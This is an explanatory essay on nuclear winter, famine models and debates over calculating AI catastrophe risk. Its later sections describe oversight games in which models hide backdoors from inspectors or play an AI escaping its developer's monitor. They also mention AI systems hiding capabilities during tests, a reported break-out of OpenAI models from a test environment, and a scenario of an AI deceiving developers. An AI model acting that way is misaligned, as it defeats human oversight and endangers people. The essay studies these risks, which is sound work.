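Researchers had paid almost no attention to smoke until 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky. In *Nuclear winter*, published in December 1983, Turco and four co-authors, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated how this would affect temperatures.

The process starts with burning cities. On flat ground with plenty of fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides and rises in one central column. It burns nearly everything inside it and can carry smoke very high. The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Rain washes out some of the soot as it rises.

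Sunlight then heats the remaining soot, which warms the surrounding air and rises further with it. This happened on a small scale after the Canadian forest fires of 2017 and the Australian fires of 2019–20. Smoke climbed into the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, and stayed there for months. Those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the air, whereas the smallest war in the Rutgers-led study would put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere.

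Soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years and spread around the world, because there is no rain to wash it out. Air there also gets warmer with height, which suppresses the vertical mixing that would bring the soot back down. Soot lower in the atmosphere usually comes out of the air within days or weeks.

Physicists describe how much light a layer of smoke blocks by its optical depth, *τ*. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is

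exp(−*τ*)

Tarter and colleagues report that an early estimate by Turco's team implied an average optical depth of about 3.5 over the Northern Hemisphere after one week. Only 3% of direct sunlight would pass through smoke that thick, although some scattered light would also reach the ground. With half as much smoke, 17% of direct sunlight would get through, and with a tenth as much, 70% would. Whether there would be a nuclear winter at all therefore depends on whether the smoke estimate is ten times too high.

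With less sunlight, land cools within days, while the oceans hold their heat much longer. The sooty air above gets warmer. Cool air under warm air tends not to rise, so fewer clouds form and less rain falls to wash the smoke out of the sky. Crops then fail from cold, dim light and lack of rain.

Turco's team projected that a 5,000-megaton war would lower land temperatures to around minus 20°C and keep them below freezing for months, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024). The team found that even 100 megatons could severely affect the climate.

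### The argument over smoke

Livermore's researchers had seen the Turco team's work before it came out, and their internal study set out its assumptions. Multiplying them together gives the amount of smoke:

680,000 km² × 30 kg/m² × ½ × 5% × ¾ ≈ 380 million tonnes

The smoke estimate is the product of five terms: the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, the share of burned fuel that becomes smoke, and the share of smoke that escapes early rain. The result is close to the 350 million tonnes that Tarter and colleagues attribute to Turco's team for city fires in a 10,000-megaton war. Tarter and colleagues had doubts about several of the terms.

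| Assumption | Turco's team | Livermore's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 680,000 km² | Smaller if materials need more heat to ignite |
| Fuel per square metre | 30 kg | Perhaps only 15 kg |
| Share of fuel that burns | Half | Could be higher |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes smoke | 5% | Could be as low as 0.2% |

Livermore estimated 150 million tonnes of smoke from cities and 58 million from forests, and warned that the total could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Its climate model still showed northern land cooling by 5 to 10°C within about two weeks, and much more in the middle of continents. The researchers questioned the quantity of smoke but accepted the mechanism, and described their findings as in "qualitative accord" with those of Turco's team.

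The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, reached a similar position in its report. Its committee considered a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal at the time. It found a "clear possibility" of severe damage to the atmosphere but would not endorse any specific figures with confidence. Joseph Knox, who helped lead the Livermore study, was relieved that the report was as good as it was. But in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (1984), a memo to Edward Teller and other colleagues, he complained that the committee had "deemphasized a bit" how little anyone knew about smoke from fires.

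In public, Teller, who had raised the question of atmospheric ignition four decades earlier, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that the uncertainties were too great to know whether a war would cool the planet, though he did not deny that it might. The dispute also mattered for military strategy, because a threat to strike first is hard to believe if the smoke from a successful strike would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

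Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists have been divided by employer ever since. University researchers tend to find severe cooling, while researchers at the weapons laboratories, which gain from spending on nuclear arms, tend to play it down. This seems partly right, but Livermore's 1983 study and some of the laboratories' recent work do not fit the pattern.

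That recent work concerns a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, which researchers began to model in 2007. One university-led group projected that global temperatures would fall by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C after five. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos studied the same war with the same climate model but also simulated the fires, which sent much less soot into the upper atmosphere. None of their runs produced a nuclear winter. The climate scientist Alan Robock and two colleagues replied that the fire Los Alamos simulated was not typical of one in a densely populated city. As Scouras and colleagues explain, the disagreement is about how much fuel a city contains and whether a firestorm develops.

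Livermore, a weapons laboratory like Los Alamos, then ran its own simulations. It found that smoke would rise higher and cool the climate more than Los Alamos had calculated, but that the cooling would be shorter than the university-led group had projected. Researchers' employers may influence which assumptions seem reasonable to them, but better data on how modern cities burn would do more to settle the question than knowing who employs the researchers.

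### From cooling to famine

The Rutgers-led team estimated how many people would starve by feeding the output of a climate model into models of fisheries and of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat). The team then calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year after a war, by which time stored food would have run out. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States and its allies.

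| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

In the smallest of these wars, the calories the world gets from the main crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years. In the largest, they fall by about 90%, and temperatures on farmland drop by almost 15°C at the worst point. For comparison, during the last Ice Age the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today.

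The death tolls depend heavily on how people behave. The last column assumes that countries stop trading food, that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can and gives the rest nothing. If countries shared food equally, fed people all the grain that now goes to animals and wasted nothing, everyone would have enough to eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but partial cooperation could save hundreds of millions of people.

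The models also leave out other factors that would raise or lower their estimates. Farmers might switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and people might eat seaweed or other foods that need little light. But shortages of fuel and fertiliser, extra ultraviolet light from ozone loss, and radioactive contamination would make the outcome worse.

The greater uncertainty is how much soot a war would put into the stratosphere. The simulations start with a given amount already there and estimate its effects. If Los Alamos is right about fires, an India–Pakistan war would cause far less famine than the table shows.

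### What official reviews have found

The US Congress requested the National Academies' independent assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its committee reviewed existing research but did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded fallout. The committee proposed four scenarios for future studies, involving 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It noted that some earlier studies had assumed countries would fire their entire arsenals, and judged that they would more likely fire about half.

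The figure of 5 billion deaths is based on a war in which 4,400 warheads all hit urban targets. That is more than twice as many warheads as in the committee's largest scenario. The committee wanted a realistic mix of urban and other targets, but it also cautioned that a real war could involve considerably more or fewer explosions than its scenarios.

The committee concluded that scientists understand the climate fairly well and the other stages much less. They do not know how much of a modern city would burn, whether the shock wave would put out fires or feed them, how high the smoke would rise, or how quickly rain would remove it. They know even less about how ecosystems, markets and governments would respond. The National Academies wrote that errors build up from one stage to the next, so no one can precisely predict the outcome of a particular war. Ross similarly reads the underlying studies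 as largely agreeing that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagreeing about whether it would get there.

The committee recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. The comparison would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from their inputs.

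The United Nations is conducting a broader review, its first such review since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war at every scale, including the radiation that the American committee left out. The panel will report to the Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its 21 members are reviewing existing research in seven working groups. They consulted governments and outside experts in New York in April 2026 and scheduled another session in Geneva for that September.

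Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported that Tomonaga, a survivor of the atomic bombings and deputy chair of the UN nuclear war panel, hopes the panel's work will show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". He said this at the launch, before the panel had done its work, and current research does not support the claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

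### Collapse or extinction

Even in the worst case in the Rutgers-led study, about 1.4 billion people would still have enough food. Most countries would lose more than three quarters of their population, but Australia and New Zealand would do much better. Australia's wheat would keep growing in the model, although refugees would probably arrive in large numbers. Humanity would die out only if something also killed everyone in the places that could still grow or catch food. None of the mechanisms researchers have proposed seems able to do that.

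Some doubt remains because most studies look at one danger at a time. Survivors would face cold, hunger, radiation, disease and perhaps further wars all at once, and Livermore's researchers called the interactions among the physical effects "seriously underanalyzed" in 1983. Together, these dangers could make a war considerably worse than the models suggest, which is a reason for uncertainty about extinction but not evidence that it would happen.

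The case for collapse is much stronger. A country that loses most of its food supply, its largest cities and its foreign trade within two years is unlikely to keep functioning as a modern state. After a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, this could happen to most countries in the Northern Hemisphere. That forecast depends on the soot reaching the stratosphere and on governments failing to share what food there is. After a smaller war, collapse might be limited to the countries that fought it and others that rely on imported food.

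Russell's 1954 warning therefore went further than later evidence supports, although it was reasonable given what scientists then knew about fallout. Torres suspects that warnings of extinction from AI are exaggerated in the same way, because killing everyone is hard. This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts extinction without explaining how it would happen, but reasoning about nuclear war does not automatically apply to AI. People in remote places would survive a nuclear war partly because nobody would be trying to kill them, whereas some AI scenarios involve a system that tries to kill everyone.

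### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published since 1947, is the best-known symbol of nuclear danger. Midnight stands for catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the *Bulletin* moved the hands from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been.

The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement each year, in consultation with a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Eighty-five seconds does not correspond to a probability or a date, and the four-second move does not mean that the risk rose by a particular amount. The setting is informative as expert opinion, a sign that people who follow these dangers think they are getting worse.

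The board that sets the Doomsday Clock now considers climate change, biological threats and AI as well as nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) calls AI "a significant and disruptive technology" and mentions concerns about the accuracy of language models in critical processes. Because the clock combines all these dangers into a single time, it doesn't show how much AI contributed to the change.

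Accounts of the Doomsday Clock differ on what midnight means. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes the clock as covering threats that could end human civilisation, while PBS News' *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI, climate change* (2026) describes it as a rating of how close humanity is to ending. Nuclear war clearly belongs on the clock if midnight means the end of civilisation, but the evidence that it could cause human extinction is weak.

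## The view that AI developers must calculate the risk first

Some researchers want AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence before they build it, and they cite the calculation on atmospheric ignition as the model. That calculation is a good example of how to rule out a catastrophe, but it never produced a probability, which these researchers want. Nobody yet knows how to do anything similar for AI.

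### Los Alamos as a standard

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined one specific catastrophe, whether the atmosphere could catch fire. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger, and they still found that it would not. Readers who distrusted them could check each assumption without sharing their general level of worry.

Exaggerating the danger in the calculation also offers some protection against bias, because it makes a reassuring answer harder to get. Teller wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to prefer such an answer. AI companies have a similar interest in finding that their products are safe.

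Other dangerous industries have to meet numerical limits. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) notes that American standards call for fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours and less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds instead. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities on a scale that ends at "critical", and in August 2026 it announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in one model, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), from the campaign group ControlAI. Such a rating describes the harm a model could do, but not how likely that harm is.

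### The Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. The name comes from the story that Arthur Compton approved the Trinity test after estimating the odds that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark said that companies could not just say they felt good about their systems and that they "have to calculate the percentage". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that Tegmark's own estimate is 90%.

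The research behind the proposal, which Tegmark did with three of his students, concerns scalable oversight, a plan for having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Developers would use a model they trust to check a slightly stronger one, use that one to check the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Every step has to work, so the chance of keeping control is the product of the chances at each step:

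*P*(control) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The Compton constant is 1 minus this product.

To estimate the chances, the researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and another plays the company's monitor. A third narrates the events and decides whether the AI escaped.

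The researchers rated the players with the Elo system, which chess federations use. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and its opponent's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then measured how a model's rating in each game depends on its general ability. As the measure of general ability, they used the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. From these trends they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, if developers chose the best number of steps.

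| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The success rates fall further as the stronger system improves. The best result, in Debate, is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

Engels and colleagues do not estimate the Compton constant, leaving that to future tests in more realistic settings. Tegmark's figure of 90% or more matches the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, so he seems to assume that a real superintelligence would be at least as hard to control as the opponents in those two games.

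This is a large assumption. The researchers prompted the models to act deceptively, and they acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. In Wargames, stronger models were hardly better at escaping than weaker ones, so the overseer's poor odds may be due more to the rules and the narrator than to a gap in intelligence. In 12% of the games, the narrator, a Google model, introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

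The calculation also assumes that developers would rely on this kind of oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production. Tegmark's 90% estimate, which is based on simplified games, is therefore best read as a warning about one plan. The chance that AI development as a whole ends in loss of control could be higher or lower.

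### The ethics of risking everyone

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The passenger refuses. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

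He admits that the cases differ, since GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes and nobody knows the probability that such a model would cause a catastrophe. But eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the taxi driver, unlike the AI developers, asked his passengers.

One way to compare such risks is to multiply the probability that everyone dies by the number of people alive. Compton's reported limit of three in a million came to about 6,900 expected deaths in 1945. A 10% risk of extinction today gives

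0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000,000 expected deaths

That is more than 100,000 times as many. The figure is an average over imagined repetitions, since in reality either everyone would die or nobody would. It applies only if the 10% refers to extinction, and not every p(doom) estimate does.

Häggström takes expected deaths seriously but does not rest his case on them. If a loss is large enough, even a minuscule probability of it can yield a large expected loss. Someone who always acted on such figures could hardly cross a street, because doing so has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe. Philosophers disagree about how to handle these cases, but the difficulty matters less when the probability is as high as 10%.

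People also disagree about how much risk would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's limit their "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, or 160 million expected deaths by the same arithmetic. He reasons that AI might save humanity from other threats to its survival. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very rough upper limit. The same probability of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths.

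Häggström declines to name a limit, but he thinks the current risk is in double digits and far too high. He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

His estimate of the current risk is a personal judgement, and his arithmetic will not persuade a reader who thinks the true figure is one in a billion. His other two arguments depend less on a number. He holds that "the onus should be on the AI developers" to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and that they have failed to do so. He also thinks they need the public's consent. Giving each person a veto, as patients have in medicine, would block almost any large project, so he proposes that voters decide in elections where AI risk is a central issue that the public understands.

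### Was Trinity a gamble?

Häggström presents Trinity as a precedent for risking everything. He writes that the project went ahead with the test despite the physicists' call for further work on atmospheric ignition, but they wrote the words he quotes thirteen months after the test. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Axios that the calculations came only after Trinity, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the danger as high as 10%. "We should do better," he said. He was right to want risk assessments beforehand, but the physicists had been working on ignition since 1942.

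Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, drew a similar lesson in a comment when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He wrote that people on the Manhattan Project thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". He fears that international competition will likewise push AI developers into "terribly excessive safety risks". He thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China is the greater danger.

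The physicists' concern was nitrogen, not oxygen, and the surviving evidence does not suggest that they knowingly gambled with the planet.

The episode is also weak evidence about how rivalry affects risk-taking. Germany had surrendered two months before Trinity, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to go ahead with the test. If Pearl Buck quoted Compton accurately, he would rather have accepted defeat by the Nazis than run a serious risk of ending the world. Castle Bravo, which the United States tested during its arms race with the Soviet Union, fits Zhao's worry better, although its designers miscalculated the yield and did not knowingly accept the danger.

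Zhao could still be right about AI. Another signatory, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, wrote that he had seen the pace of development pressure companies to cut corners on safety. This is one employee's impression, but it is more relevant to how AI companies behave than the events in New Mexico in 1945.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose that an AI company did publish a calculation and reported a very low risk. The public would still have to ask how likely the company was to have made a mistake. The formula that separates sound from flawed calculations applies here too: a safety report covers only the risk if its own argument is sound, and the risk from a possible flaw has to be added. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how large that addition can be. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand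 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the flaw adds

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what the report claims. The first row of the table is their example. The other rows apply the formula to cases from the AI debate, with made-up values for the chance of a flaw.

| Reported risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
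|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 3 in a million (Compton's limit) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 13 in a million |
| 1 in a million (an imagined AI company) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% (Tegmark's figure) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 50% |

In the third row, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so cutting the reported risk from one in a million to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. The last row shows that the formula can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities just as it raises very low ones. People who apply the formula to reassuring calculations should therefore apply it to Tegmark's too.

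Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. One study of medical research estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

Physicists have made such mistakes when assessing a threat to the whole planet. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, an influential analysis put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the reported risk.

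The safety case was flawed. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, however dangerous the collisions were. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed the problem in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake was harmless.

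*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. No human argument is nearly that reliable. The published case for safety was stronger than this number because it had several layers. Physicists argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, and that even if black holes did not evaporate, any able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

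Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments, so that one can hold if another fails, and a "red team" whose job is to find the danger. The atmospheric ignition calculation had independent support, because the bomb was also far too small to heat enough air. Ord and colleagues also warn that cautious assumptions are not enough on their own, because an analyst can exaggerate every known quantity and still have the wrong model.

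### Can anyone calculate the risk from AI?

The physicists could calculate an upper limit because they understood the forces between nuclei and knew roughly how large a nitrogen nucleus is. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how training shapes what a system will later do in situations its developers never tested, so it is hard for them to be sure that any estimate overstates the danger. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google, who also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

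Nitrogen also reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, whereas a capable AI system might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Häggström raises this possibility as one of his objections to the evaluations that companies run before releasing a model. He adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a company has to run a model internally to test it. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI supports this last concern, since the company's models broke out of their test environment.

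Atmospheric ignition could happen in only one basic way, but AI could cause a catastrophe either by escaping human control or by doing exactly what its users want. A Compton constant covers only loss of control. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, possibly including cheap and simple "recipes for ruin" that would let a few people end civilisation. He regards loss of control as a special case of this wider problem. A company could show that its own system was controllable and still leave most of the danger he describes out of its calculation.

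Trinity also had a single moment of decision. In AI, several companies release new models every few months, and a calculation for one model may not apply to the next. Engels and colleagues allow for repeated risks with a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If each round of oversight fails with probability *p* and there is a round every *τ* years, the half-life is

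*t*½ = *τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*)

With a 10% chance of failure once a year, the half-life is about 6.6 years. The formula shows why a risk that seems tolerable once may be intolerable when repeated, and why taking such risks less often would help. But it treats *p* as constant, although both AI systems and the methods for controlling them are changing quickly, and someone still has to supply a value for *p*.

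### Acting without a calculation

The usual reply is that a missing calculation is a reason for caution. On this view, if the Los Alamos physicists had been unable to limit the rate of nitrogen fusion, they should have delayed the test rather than assumed that the air was safe. Price, a philosopher and former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. Anyone who dismisses warnings about extinction would need to be extremely confident that the warnings are wrong, he says, and he doubts that the critics have checked whether they are.

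Price also answers the objection that AI risk has no objective probability. He writes that people who manage risks often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements, and cannot avoid doing so when doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. They had no large set of trials to prove it, managers overruled them, and seven people died.

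Price's argument justifies taking the danger seriously, but it does not show what a cautious developer should do. Delay has drawbacks too, particularly if AI could prevent other disasters, as Aaronson hopes, or if a less careful rival would take the lead. Those drawbacks are also uncertain, although Häggström would answer that few of them compare with extinction.

Critics of the Compton constant can accept all this and still object that an invented number adds nothing. A percentage looks like a measurement even when it is a guess, and people repeat it without its assumptions. People have repeated Compton's own supposed figure this way, and their versions differ by up to a factor of 90. Buck wrote three in a million, Engels and colleagues three in 100,000, and PC Gamer one in three million.

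When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the Challenger space shuttle accident, he found that NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the actual risk at around one in 100. The managers' official figure gave false comfort, but asking for numbers was still useful because it exposed a thousandfold disagreement that both groups could otherwise have hidden by calling the risk small.

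Estimates of AI risk can likewise be useful for showing how far apart people are, but they cannot establish who is right. A law that required companies to report a Compton constant below some limit would therefore mostly reward optimistic assumptions. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, warned in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that arbitrary thresholds could hold back innovation without capturing the real danger. She wants any slowdown to depend on rigorous measurements of risk, but no such measurements yet exist for loss of control.

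Companies could follow much of the Los Alamos method without reporting a probability. They could list the ways a system might escape control, state what would have to be true for each to be impossible, and let outsiders look for flaws in the argument. Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. Researchers have proposed a structure for a safety case that would justify deploying a powerful AI system that might be misaligned, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

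## The view that predicted catastrophes do not come

People who dismiss warnings about AI often point out that experts have been predicting the end of civilisation for a century, and it hasn't come. That record is a good reason not to accept a forecast of extinction just because an alarmed expert made it, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is safe. Even the long absence of nuclear war leaves its yearly risk very uncertain.

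### A century of failed predictions

The political scientist John Mueller has long argued that people exaggerate nuclear danger. In September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was still in the news, Mueller extended the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. The paper starts with the years after the First World War, when a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. After the Second World War, H. G. Wells thought the end of "everything we call life" was near, and the American diplomat Joseph Grew considered a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world".

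In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential theorists of international relations, wrote that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war", which would be nuclear, and that nothing could prevent it. Three years later Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* warned that people would soon have to choose between destroying themselves and eliminating nuclear weapons. They did neither, and the Cold War ended with almost no violence. According to Mueller, the alarmists then warned about Japan, China and terrorism before turning to AI.

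Other sceptics cite failed predictions about food and population. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as one more in a long run of scares, all of which turned out to be mistaken. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s some writers thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people. It now has 8 billion, and obesity is a widespread problem.

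*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* compares today's mood with that of the 1920s and argues that fears of extinction surge when science, technology and geopolitics change quickly, then fade as people get used to the changes. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also suggests there may be a common pattern behind the many predictions of technological apocalypse, but says each has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. If alarm rises whenever the world changes fast, whether or not the danger is real, then alarm alone is poor evidence of danger and no evidence of safety.

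Sceptics can strengthen their case by explaining why the predictions failed. Many forecasters extended a trend without accounting for how people would respond to it. Farmers learned to grow far more food per hectare, and American and Soviet leaders found ways to avoid fighting each other. Today's forecasts about AI could fail for the same reason if developers and governments respond to problems as they appear.

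Unlike a list of failed predictions, this version of the argument gives a reason they failed that might also apply to AI. But people can only respond to a problem they notice in time. Famines and arms races develop visibly over years, while researchers who expect loss of control worry about an AI system that behaves well until it is too capable to correct.

The lists are also unreliable as a record, because Mueller and CSIS chose cases where the prediction had failed. A fair record would include warnings that proved right, such as those about tobacco, and disasters that too few people worried about beforehand, such as the poisoning of children by leaded petrol. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, disputes the usual list of foolish fears, which includes the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work, as happened to many of them.

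Even the prediction about the next European war was partly right. The war came and killed tens of millions of people, although armies hardly used gas in battle and European civilisation survived. Nobody can say how often expert warnings of catastrophe come true without a record of warnings chosen regardless of their outcome. Most of the warnings on Mueller's list were also about war between great powers, so they are a better guide to forecasts of war than of a new technology's effects.

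### A forecast that survival cannot refute

Mueller thinks today's alarmists have hedged more than Morgenthau did, since anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim to have been "90 percent right" if humanity survives.

His logic is correct. Suppose that Evan Hubinger puts the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The chance of surviving the decade is 90% on Hubinger's figure and 99.9% on the sceptic's. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by only

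0.999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

or about eleven to ten. Someone who found the two estimates equally believable beforehand would have almost no reason to change their mind.

People check weather forecasts by collecting many of them and counting how often it rains when the forecaster says 10%. The same method would work for catastrophes if experts had made many independent forecasts. If 44 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be about 1%. But most of the predictions sceptics cite came without a probability, and the current estimates for AI are all about the same event.

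The sceptic's 0.1% is just as hard to refute, because if extinction came, nobody would be left to point out the error. Forecasts of nuclear war have a similar problem. *Ukraine post 8*, on the risk that the war in Ukraine would turn nuclear, concludes that scoring rules and wagers are "essentially useless" for such questions. It still tries to estimate the risk by splitting it into steps, such as a conventional clash between NATO and Russia.

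The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued publicly about this with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander challenged him to a debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling most doom scenarios "preposterous" and debates a spectator sport. He thought any bets should be about verifiable predictions.

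Some warnings do make such predictions. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be on humanity's side, cures most diseases, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remarks that 2027, which its authors called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so surviving 2027 will not refute that part of the story.

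The earlier stages of the scenario will be testable, even though survival alone will never settle the matter. The scenario requires AI systems to become extremely capable and to deceive their developers about their goals. If AI systems became far more capable over several years and stayed easy to correct, this would be real evidence against the people who expect loss of control. Incidents like the July 2026 break-out at OpenAI are evidence for their view.

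### Who gains from the warnings

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the whole debate over probabilities. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He says companies drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand. In this story, AI is dangerous because its creators are geniuses, and progress is so inevitable that nobody could decline to build it.

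Ball is dismayed that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger hardly asked where the pair's claims came from and assumed that the people building the technology must know best. The columnist George Pitcher is blunter, alleging in *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill us all, because the attention brings investment. Axios noted that Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people took it for either a gaffe or fear marketing.

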